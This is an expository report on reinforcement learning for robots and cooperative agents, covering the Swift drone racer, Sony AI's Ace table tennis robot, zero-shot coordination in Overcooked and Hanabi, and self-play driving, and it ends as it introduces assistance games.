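An agent faces *partial observability* when its observations leave out something about the present state that affects what happens next. The Markov decision process then also needs a set of possible observations and a function $O(o \mid s)$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ when the true state is $s$. The agent has to choose its actions based on the observations. In chess, the observation and the state are the same. In table tennis, a single image shows where the ball is, but not how fast it is moving or spinning, and no image shows where the opponent intends to hit it next. A series of observations can reveal some of the missing information.

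*Latency* is the time between an event and the robot's response to it. It includes the time to capture and process an image, run the policy and get the motors moving. A table tennis ball travelling at 20 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. In 230 milliseconds, roughly the latency of a top human player, it would cover 4.6 metres, more than the length of the table.

Latency makes even a fully visible world partly hidden, because the robot sees where things were a moment ago. Suppose that the delay lasts $d$ decision steps. The robot has then sent $d$ commands whose effects it has not yet seen. Its designers can give the policy those commands along with the latest observation:

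$$(o_{t-d},\ a_{t-d},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1})$$

If the old observation showed the complete state, this list contains everything the robot can know about the current state. It can't include surprises during the delay, such as a ball clipping the net.

### Why tree search rarely carries over

In a *continuous action* space, an action is one or more numbers from a range, such as the torque for each joint, instead of a choice from a list. Tree search needs a list. A program can make one by allowing only certain settings, but the list quickly becomes too long. With only 11 settings for each joint, an arm with seven joints has

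$$11^7 = 19{,}487{,}171$$

possible actions at each instant. Go has at most 361 points on which to place a stone. The 800 simulations that AlphaZero ran per move in training were enough to try every point on an empty board twice, but they would cover about 0.004 percent of the arm's actions. Eleven settings are also very coarse for a movement as precise as a table tennis stroke. With 101 settings per joint, there would be more than 100 trillion actions.

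The robot also has to decide quickly. The table tennis robot Ace makes a decision every 32 milliseconds. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second in its matches, so it could have examined about 1,900 in that time. An actor network needs no search because it outputs the action directly. For the seven-joint arm, it can produce an average and a spread for each joint, 14 numbers in all, and draw the command from those bell curves.

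Some researchers have tried to search anyway. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) points out that MuZero had only worked in domains with few enough actions for the search to list them all. It introduces Sampled MuZero, which samples a small number of actions from the full range, searches only among those, and uses them to find and evaluate improvements to the policy. *Continuous Control for Searching and Planning with a Learned Model* (Yang, Wei and Duvaud, 2020) also extends MuZero to continuous actions. Its version outperformed Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method without search, on two fairly simple simulated control tasks.

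The weakness of sampling is that the search can't find an action missing from the sample. In the chess example at the start of this report, the half-trained network gave the mating rook move a probability of 2 percent, and the search still found it because it was on the list of legal moves. Ten moves drawn at random from the network's probabilities would leave out the mating move about four times in five. But in a continuous space, an action close to the best one is often nearly as good, so missing the best one may matter less than in chess.

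Search also needs a reliable prediction of what each action will do. Engineers have long used *model predictive control*, in which a program uses equations of motion to plan a short sequence of commands, carries out the first part and then plans again. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, compared their learned policy with planning methods of this kind. The planners did as well as the policy or better when given simplified physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's state, but their performance collapsed when those conditions no longer held.

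### Swift and the drone champions

In drone racing, pilots fly drones through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres per hour, wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. Kaufmann and colleagues built Swift, a drone that races using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. A conventional program combines the sensor readings with a map of the track to estimate where the drone is. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, turns this estimate into commands for thrust and rates of rotation.

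The reward had two main parts, one for progress towards the next gate and one for keeping that gate in the camera's view. The second part helps because a drone that can see the gate has a better estimate of its own position. Go needs no such reward, since players can always see the whole board.

To narrow the reality gap, the researchers flew the drone around the track while external cameras, which were not used in the races, measured its exact position. They compared these measurements with the estimates from the drone's own sensors and the simulator's predictions. The sensor errors were partly random, so the researchers modelled them with a method that gives a range of likely errors. The errors in the flight physics were mostly repeatable, so for each situation they used the average error from the most similar recorded situations. They added both error models to the simulator and continued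 training there.

The 75-metre track had seven gates. Three champions practised on it for a week, then raced Swift over three laps, using drones of the same weight, shape and power.

| Pilot | Title | Races won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | Drone Racing League world champion, 2019 | 5 of 9 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 4 of 7 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 6 of 9 |

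Swift won 15 of its 25 races against the pilots, but an equally matched racer would win at least that many about one time in five. The times are stronger evidence that Swift was the better racer. It set the fastest race time by half a second, and its laps were faster on average and more consistent than the pilots'.

Some of Swift's advantage came from faster reactions. Its latency was 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and it left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier. It also had sensors that measured the drone's acceleration, which the pilots couldn't feel. But its camera took only 30 images a second, while theirs took 120. Swift also gained time in tight turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it learned, through its value function, to optimize over a longer stretch of track, while human pilots plan about one gate ahead. If so, training can provide some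 of the foresight that a game program gets from search.

Swift had no information about its opponent. It always flew for the fastest expected time, so it could take unnecessary risks when it was ahead and too few when it was behind. The human pilots slowed down when they had a safe lead. Of Swift's ten losses, four followed collisions with the other drone, four followed collisions with a gate, and two happened because it was slower. Swift also depended on the track looking as it had in training, and its training didn't cover recovering from a crash. Human pilots could carry on after hitting something at full speed if the drone still worked.

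### Table tennis before and after 2024

A table tennis player has to respond to each of the opponent's shots, whereas a drone racer can mostly ignore the other drone. Robotics researchers have held robot table tennis contests since the 1980s. The engineer John Billingsley helped start them with a 1983 paper called "Robot Ping-Pong".

In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot reached the level of a solid amateur at table tennis. It learned in a simulator, then played on real hardware without further training. The researchers based the simulated shots on real play and added more in rounds, so the robot practised against a growing range of shots that people hit. It also adjusted to new opponents during a match. It won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played before. It beat every beginner and won 55 percent of its matches against intermediate players, but lost to all the most advanced ones.

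Ace comes from Sony AI, a research division of Sony. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, by Dürr, El Gheche, Maeda and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026, volume 652, pages 886 to 891), is the main account of it. Peter Dürr, who led the project, says in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) that earlier teams often combined good cameras with off-the-shelf robots and did not optimize the hardware or sensing as thoroughly.

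### How Ace sees and moves

Nine cameras around the court take 200 images a second, and software combines their views to locate the ball in three dimensions. Three other units measure spin by following the logo printed on the ball. According to Sony AI (2026), each of these units uses movable mirrors and a telephoto lens to keep a camera pointed at the ball. The camera registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of recording whole images at fixed intervals.

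The ball's spin needs its own sensors because it is so fast. Sony AI's project website, *Ace Research Project*, reports more than 160 turns per second in top-level play. At 200 images a second, a ball spinning that fast makes 0.8 of a turn between images, which looks the same as 0.2 of a turn in the other direction. The spin units take up to 700 measurements a second, so the ball makes less than a quarter of a turn between measurements and the direction is clear.

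Ace's arm has two sliding joints, which carry it quickly across the court, and six rotating joints. A cup on the arm holds the ball for one-armed serves. Ace takes about 10 milliseconds to perceive the ball and 20.2 milliseconds from perception to movement, compared with about 230 milliseconds for an elite player.

Ace's policy chooses the arm's next movement every 32 milliseconds. The project website also lists a control rate of 1,000 cycles a second, presumably because a faster controller turns each decision into a stream of motor commands. Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*, estimates that a player has less than half a second to react to a shot, enough time for Ace to make at most 15 decisions. Ace can therefore correct a stroke that has already begun. In one rally, the ball clipped the net and changed course, and Ace adjusted in time and won the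 point.

### Training on single shots

Dürr and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with *Soft Actor-Critic*, an off-policy actor-critic method. It looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and small when it nearly always picks the same one. The factor $\alpha$ sets the weight of this variety relative to the reward $r_t$. The bonus keeps the policy from settling on the first stroke that works. During training, the critic also received exact information about the simulated ball, the same kind of privileged training that OpenAI used for its robot hand. Dürr says he hadn't expected this to work on a physical robot.

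An episode was a single shot. The simulator produced an incoming ball, starting from the recorded shots of human players, and the policy tried to return it. The simulated ball had to behave like a real one in three situations: in flight, when bouncing off the table, and when hitting the racket. For each, the researchers combined a physical formula with a learned correction. In outline,

$$\hat{x}' = f(x) + g_\theta(x)$$

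where $x$ is the ball's position, velocity and spin, $f$ is the formula's prediction of what these will be a moment later, and $g_\theta$ is a model trained on the difference between earlier predictions and measurements. Kaufmann and colleagues had corrected Swift's simulator on the same principle.

The corrections are only as accurate as the data behind them. As opponents hit harder, the team discovered that its model overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so smashes that landed on the table in the simulator flew too far in reality. The team could only collect data on such shots once Ace was good enough to make people play them. Playing stronger opponents therefore helped the team improve the simulator, and with it the robot.

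The team developed Ace's serves with a search that ran before the match, not with reinforcement learning. A server has time to choose a stroke, and nothing the opponent does affects it. A genetic algorithm generated and recombined many serving motions in simulation, looking for fast serves with a lot of spin, and the team then tested the best ones on the real robot. In its matches against elite players in April 2025, Ace won 16 points directly from its serve and its opponents won eight, so some of its success came from strokes it hadn't learned by reinforcement learning.

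### Why winning could not be the reward

AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning. Dürr and colleagues acknowledge that Ace couldn't train this way because they had no model of how people play. Simulating a whole match requires predicting how a person would respond to each of Ace's returns. A recording shows how one player hit one ball, but not how the player would have answered a different return. So Ace never trained by playing whole matches against itself, and its surrogate reward covered one shot at a time.

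Two other accounts differ on this point. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, says in *Inside Project Ace* that the robot "plays against itself to improve", and Walia also mentions self-play. The *Nature* article is more detailed, and Sony AI's later *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) agrees with it. The later piece explains that Ace has to face stronger and stronger people to collect data on how they play, which would be unnecessary if it improved through self-play alone.

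Ace's reward led it to hit the ball soon after the bounce, even when it would have done better to move back and wait. Dürr says that nobody intended this habit, and that it may limit the variety of Ace's shots. A reward for a single return also leaves out tactics, such as playing two safe shots to the left to win the point on the right. In the 2025 matches, Ace picked a skill at random for each shot from a collection of trained networks, which made it less predictable. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that most of the reinforcement learning went into strokes, and that tactics and strategy can still improve.

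The lack of a model of human play also rules out search over tactics, because the search would have to predict how the opponent would respond. Tactics otherwise look like the most practical part of table tennis to search. By 2026 a single network could perform nine skills, combining three directions with three kinds of spin. Nine choices for each of five shots give 59,049 sequences, which a computer can handle.

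### Ace against elite and professional players

In April 2025 Ace played five elite players and two professionals. The elite players had more than ten years of experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. Ace won three of its five matches against them, according to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, *Robotics*, 2026). It lost both matches against the professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, but won one game.

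Ace returned more than 75 percent of balls with spin of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second. That is less than half the highest spin the project website mentions. Walia writes that the professionals exploited Ace's limited reach and speed and its trouble with extreme or deceptive shots.

In December 2025 Ace beat one professional and lost to another. Between February and April 2026 it played eight current or former world-ranked players and beat seven of them at least once. Each percentage in the table covers only a few best-of-three matches.

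| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | External umpires | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 17 February | No | 100% |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 26 February | No | 75% |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 4 March | No | 0% |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 18 March | No | 100% |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 18 March | No | 100% |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 25 March | Yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 25 March | Yes | 33% |
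| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 25 March | Yes | 50% |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 21 April | Yes | 100% |

The matches against Nagao, Shiomi, Ono and Okano had no external umpires, but Sony AI describes them as internal assessments that followed the official rules. Even without these matches, the result is impressive, because Ace beat each of the other four players at least once, including Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals with the Japanese women's team.

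The company also says that Ace can consistently outperform professional players. The results support this better for women than for men. Ace won all its matches against three of the four women and lost only about one match to the fourth, but it won all its matches against only one of the four men. Hirano guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The guess for men seems generous, since Ono, who won every match against Ace, was ranked 357th in April 2026.

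Ace improved between 2025 and 2026 for several reasons at once. The team enlarged the policy to about 4.5 million weights, roughly twice its former size, and the critic to 51.5 million, about eight times its former size. A critic doesn't run during a match, so it can grow without slowing the robot down. The training shots now included those of professionals, and a new reward encouraged Ace to move into position early. In outline, the reward was proportional to

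$$D\,\frac{\Delta t}{\Delta x}$$

where $D$ measures how freely the arm can move when it hits the ball, $\Delta t$ is the time between the bounce and the hit, and $\Delta x$ is how far the robot's base moves in that time. A robot that is already in the right place has a small $\Delta x$ and earns more. The reward also favours waiting longer after the bounce, so it may help against the habit of hitting too early. But the engineers also removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot's base, fitted stronger motors to two joints and made ball detection slightly faster. The matches can't show how much of the improvement came from learning.

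### How much the contests prove

Billingsley objects that Sony used far more equipment than any human player has. He says in *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026) that the team went at the task "mob-handed", and that a person with two eyes has little chance against so many cameras. Spranger replies in the same article that the team kept the robot's speed and reach comparable to those of a skilled athlete. He says it would have been easy to build a machine that hit the ball back too fast for anyone to return.

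Spranger's answer addresses the arm but not the cameras or the reaction time. Because Ace reacts in 20 milliseconds, it can wait to see where the ball is going, while a human opponent has to guess and start moving earlier. Its wins therefore don't show how good its decisions are apart from its speed. Repeating the matches with its camera data delayed by 200 milliseconds could be one way to find out.

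The equipment also matters for the argument from games to robots, because it partly restores the full observability of board games. Ace has twelve sensors aimed at one small ball on an empty court, so it can observe nearly everything that matters except the opponent's intentions. Swift is better evidence that a robot can cope with partial observability, because it flew with one camera, although it had a map of the track. A factory could surround a workbench with cameras, as Sony did with its court. A household robot would more often have to work with limited sensing, as Swift did, and without a reliable map, because people move things.

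The contests show that a robot can do without search when its opponents have no time to search either. AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without search, but its opponents could still have searched. In a rally, the lack of time hurts the person more than the robot. The robot loses this advantage in slower work such as clearing a table, where a person can stop to think about which glass to move first. Ace's weakness in tactics suggests that fast reactions are a poor substitute for such planning.

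Ace probably also benefited from its opponents' unfamiliarity with it. All eight professionals in 2026 were playing it for the first time, and a short match leaves little time to find weaknesses. Hirano said she usually reads an opponent's emotions but had no idea what the robot was thinking. Most of the opponents in the 2025 matches were also new to Ace, though at least one had faced it before. Shiomi played Ace again three weeks after first facing it, and its win rate against her rose from 75 to 100 percent. This is some evidence that people can't quickly learn to counter Ace's style, but it comes from one player, and Sony AI was still improving the robot that spring.

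Ace does one task on a custom-built arm. Retraining made it better at table tennis, but the results don't show that the same policy could catch a falling glass. Walia sees Ace's quick reactions as a step towards robots that can safely share a space with people. Quick reactions would help, but the matches didn't test whether Ace could do this safely, because the players stayed on their own side of the table, out of the arm's reach. In the early years they also wore helmets, pads and glasses, which the team dropped only after validating the robot and obtaining safety certification.

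## Opponents and partners

The fifth premise, that the other player is an opponent, is false when a robot and a person carry a table together. Ace's opponents wanted it to miss, whereas this person wants the robot to succeed. Collaboration can still be harder than competition if the robot learned by self-play, because its only partners were copies of itself.

### Why good opponents fit together and good partners may not

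In a *zero-sum game*, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a *common-payoff game*, such as two people carrying a table through a door, both players receive the same reward.

Take a two-player zero-sum game in which the first player follows the policy $\pi$, the second follows $\sigma$, and $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the first player's expected reward. By the minimax theorem, every finite game of this kind has a value $v$ such that

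$$\max_\pi \min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma) = v = \min_\sigma \max_\pi u(\pi,\sigma)$$

The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee against the most damaging opponent, and the right side is the least to which the second player can hold the first. An optimal policy for the first player therefore earns at least $v$ against any opponent. If optimal policies for the two players come from separate laboratories, the result is still exactly $v$, because the first player's policy guarantees at least $v$ and the second player's concedes at most $v$.

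This guarantee covers optimal policies, which self-play doesn't always find. In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) mention a popular learning rule that cycles in some games with hidden information. Even strong Go programs have weaknesses that people can exploit.

Common-payoff games have no such guarantee. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that should earn it 3 points against a perfect opponent, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program tries for 8 points that depend on the human's next move. The human makes a mistake there too, and both players get 1, the worst possible result.

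Partners can fail even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose that two people walk towards each other in a corridor. They score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. If one keeps left with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, their expected score is

$$J(p,q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

In self-play both walkers have the same policy, so if each keeps left with probability $p$, their expected score is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is lowest at $p = 0.5$ and rises to 1 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, so training amplifies any slight initial preference. About half of training runs produce an agent that always keeps left, and the rest produce one that always keeps right. Two agents from separate runs average 0.5, no better than choosing sides at random. More training won't help, because each agent already scores 1 with its copy, the only partner it trains with.

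If one walker wanted to block the other, the same encounter in the corridor would be a zero-sum game. The walker trying to get past could choose a side by tossing a coin and succeed half the time, whatever the blocker had learned.

*Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a partner never met in training. Researchers often test it by *cross-play*, pairing agents from separate training runs of the same method. Cross-play is easy to run because it needs no human participants. The corridor agents would fail this test immediately.

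### Cooking with copies and with people

Carroll and colleagues based a test for partners on the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and serve it. Every soup served earns both players 20 points. The five kitchen layouts include Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, and Coordination Ring, where the two have to travel around a narrow loop without blocking each other.

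The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each layout and split the recordings into two sets. They used one set to train a *human model*, a network that imitates people's moves. They used the other to train a second model, which took the place of a real person in the tests.

One agent learned by ordinary self-play, another came from a population of three agents that practised with each other, and a third trained by reinforcement learning with the human model as its partner. The third agent had to start with self-play in most layouts, because otherwise it tended to let the human model do all the work. The researchers also tested the human model itself as a player.

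The self-play and population agents scored very well with their training partners, but with the stand-in for a person they struggled to match even the plain human model. The agent trained with the human model did much better, and came closer to an agent that had practised with the stand-in. Part of the self-play agents' drop in score was unavoidable, because the stand-in was a weaker cook than they were, but the higher scores of these last two agents show that a better partner could have scored more.

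The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both the self-play and population agents in three layouts, and about as high as the better of them in the other two. The effect was weaker than in simulation. The researchers had excluded 41 games, many of them by players who just watched the agent or got in its way. When they included these uncooperative games, the advantage over the population agent remained significant, but the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

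Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In one layout, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver soup, even if the person was standing in the way, and people learned to move aside. The human model couldn't learn during a game. It also imitated people poorly in two of the layouts, which made it less useful for training its partner there.

The corridor problem occurred in practice in Coordination Ring. Self-play agents usually expected traffic to go in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and they kept bumping into people who went the other way until the person gave in.

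### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar kitchens

An agent can also fail with a new partner because the partner leads it into situations it has never seen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that this explains most of the failures in Overcooked. In a guessing game they use as an illustration, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons, each of which lights one of its own two bulbs. Odd-numbered bulbs always mean one animal and even-numbered bulbs the other, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice prefers. Agents trained by self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that its own Alice used.

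To test the idea in Overcooked, the researchers paired agents from ten training runs and saved every tenth situation from their games. They then kept training each agent with its own copy, but started the practice games from the saved situations. No agent ever trained with a different partner. The table shows the average scores.

| Layout | Self-play: with copy | Self-play: with others | Saved situations: with copy | Saved situations: with others |
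|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The explanation works well for Forced Coordination, where the gap between copies and strangers nearly disappeared. It works less well for Coordination Ring, where 71 points of the 118-point gap remained. This is the layout where agents have to agree on a direction, so some of the remaining gap may come from incompatible habits.

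Given this criticism, the human model in the earlier study may have helped its partner by creating more varied situations, whether or not it played like a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population training should also have created variety but hadn't helped.

Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination and built a replacement, OvercookedV2. Its cooks can see only part of the kitchen, and sometimes only one of them knows the recipe. Some layouts require the cooks to work out a way of communicating during the game. Training in more situations was not enough to solve the new layouts, and every method tested struggled with many of them.

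### Avoiding arbitrary choices

*Other-Play* tries to prevent agents from relying on arbitrary habits in the first place. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, start from the symmetries of a game, meaning the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important, such as swapping two card colours. During training, each agent plays with a copy that sees the game under a random relabelling $\phi$. The training program looks for

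$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $J$ is their shared score. A habit that depends on a particular label now fails in training, as it would with a stranger.

In one example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on a 1-point lever, and agents from separate training runs match about one time in nine. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one both can identify without agreeing beforehand.

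Other-Play can't solve the corridor, however. Swapping left and right turns $p$ into $1-p$, so the average over both labellings is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every $p$. The walkers would need a third option that looks the same under both labellings, such as turning sideways to squeeze past each other. Even a suitable alternative may not be enough. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that several policies can tie for the best Other-Play score and still be incompatible.

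Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other limited hints about colours and numbers and try to play the cards in order, for up to 25 points. The researchers added Other-Play to an existing self-play method, with and without an extra training task in which the network predicted whether its own cards were safe to play or discard.

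| Training | With own training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained with ordinary self-play had developed private codes. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run used the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removed most of this confusion with almost no loss of performance in self-play. But card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, so symmetry didn't entirely explain the private codes.

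Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents from training runs that differed only in their random starting point, more than twice its average with people, so an agent with good cross-play scores can still do poorly with people.

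### Many partners and many kitchens

*Fictitious Co-Play* trains a new agent with a fixed collection of varied partners. These partners are copies of several self-play agents that began training from different random starting points, saved at early, middle and late stages. Their habits vary with the starting point and their skill with the stage.

In the corridor, such a collection would include agents that keep left and agents that keep right. If the new agent can see the other's first step, it can learn to match it and score 1 with everybody. Varied partners give the agent a reason to watch them, which self-play never does. The variety wouldn't help if both walkers had to choose at the same instant.

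Gemp and colleagues, whose team at DeepMind developed the method, report that it performed strongly with people in Overcooked without human data. But it doesn't prepare an agent for a new kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained in a single layout failed in new ones. They also describe a 2025 result by Jha and colleagues, in which self-play across many generated kitchens helped an agent work with new people and in new kitchens. Jha's team also tried adding varied partners, but the combination performed poorly with standard networks.

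Zhang and colleagues made the combination work by training partners through self-play, saving copies from different stages of training, and then training a new agent with all the copies. Both rounds of training used many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later. This requires guessing the partner's next move, so it pushes the network to keep track of the partner. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this prediction task.

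The agent adjusted to how skilled its partner was. In one situation, it could put an onion in a nearby pot that would then still need another, or in a different pot that needed just one more. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually chose the nearby pot, since the partner was likely to fill it. With a poorly trained one, it tended to complete the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

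In a test, 73 people played a short game with each of six types of agent. The new agent earned the highest average score, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, including the Fictitious Co-Play agent. It had never trained on the two layouts in the test, while four of the other five had trained separately on each. This is the best evidence so far that agents can learn to work with strangers in Overcooked without human data, though two small kitchens cover few of the ways people cooperate.

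### Learning to drive from self-play

The strongest evidence against the importance of the fifth premise comes from simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, all controlled by the same network. Over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, the policy learned to merge in heavy traffic and turn across oncoming cars.

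The researchers then tested the policy on three public benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without further training. It beat the best previous system on each, even though each of those systems had been built or trained for its benchmark. The scenes in nuPlan and Waymax come from recordings of real traffic. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. They attributed the rest to the benchmark. For example, other cars swerved into the policy's car, or the scene began with a collision.

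If self-play can prepare a car for human traffic, it might also prepare a robot for a human partner. On these benchmarks, however, the other cars followed fairly simple rules for keeping their distance, and in Waymax they also followed paths that people had driven; none had a live driver. The policy's most impressive figure, an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from traffic made up entirely of its own copies, all set to drive cautiously. It is a self-play score, like the 1 that each corridor agent earns with its twin. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation, and that claims about real roads would have to wait for methods of transferring the policy.

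Driving differs from the corridor in several ways that help explain the benchmark results. Roads settle many arbitrary choices in advance. Lanes show which side to drive on, and the Gigaflow reward favoured keeping to the lane and penalized running red lights and stop signs. The policy learned human conventions from the map and the reward, without copying any human driver. *TerraZero* (2026), another self-play driving project, reports that its policies drove on the left where traffic does so, without being trained specifically to do it.

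Drivers can also see each other and adjust, and they mostly need to stay out of each other's way. A driver who can't tell what another driver will do can often slow down and wait. Two people carrying a table can't resolve every disagreement this way, because they have to move together.

Gigaflow also added a lot of variety to plain self-play. Each simulated driver received its own mixture of reward weights, hidden from the others, so some were cautious and a few drove against the traffic. The program stretched, flipped and distorted the maps too. The learner therefore met varied partners in varied surroundings, much as Zhang and colleagues' cook did. The driving results support self-play with this added variety much more than practice with identical copies.

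### Staying close to human play

Another remedy keeps self-play but penalizes the agent for straying too far from what people do. Researchers used it for Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) credit this work with producing agents that coordinated better with people, and they apply the idea to driving in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

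They first trained a small network $\tau$ to imitate recorded drivers. Then they trained the driving policy $\pi$ by self-play with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\right)\right]$$

The second term is large when $\pi$ gives a low probability to actions that people often take after the observation $o$, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The reward was just +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. By the researchers' count, Gigaflow had needed nine separately tuned reward terms to produce natural driving.

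In the corridor, a small penalty of this kind could be enough to make the policy keep right. At $p = 0.5$, self-play favors neither side, so even weak evidence that people keep right can push training in that direction, and self-play then strengthens the preference. This may be why the driving policy needed so little human data. The table shows results on 10,000 new scenes, in which all the other cars replayed recorded human driving.

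| Training | Human driving data | Collisions at fault | Left the road | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Imitation, with fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. It also more than doubled the rate of leaving the road, so the share of safe trips hardly changed. The benefit was clearer in how the policies drove. Plain self-play produced fast drivers that squeezed through narrow gaps, while the penalized policies kept more distance and gave way at junctions. Their at-fault collisions were also less severe. The share with a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent.

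Replayed cars can't react, so this test may exaggerate some dangers and miss others. A real driver might brake for a car that pushes in, or swerve when that car does something no person would do. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results would carry over to real roads. *SPACeR* (2025), which also combines self-play with a model of human driving, names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies in real traffic. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the Gigaflow results, with the long-term goal of driving in Tartu, Estonia. Its policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

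## Robots that help people whose goals they do not know

In *Overcooked*, both cooks know they are making soup. A robot that helps someone cook a real dinner or put up a shelf often has to find out what the person wants while working. It faces both an unfamiliar partner and an unknown reward, so neither the third nor the fifth premise holds.

How much a robot has to find out about a person depends on how closely the two work together. In *coexistence*, they share a space but have separate tasks. A robot mopping the floor while somebody cooks mainly has to anticipate where the cook will step. In *cooperation*, they take turns at the same task. A robot passing screws to a person assembling a chair has to guess which screws the person needs next, and when. In *physical collaboration*, they hold the same object at once. A robot helping a person carry a table through a door has to respond continuously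 to the forces from the person's hands. Most of the experiments below concern cooperation.

### A shared reward that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described helping as a game. Their model, now usually called an *assistance game*, has two players who share one reward, but only the human knows what it is. Formally, the game is

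$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

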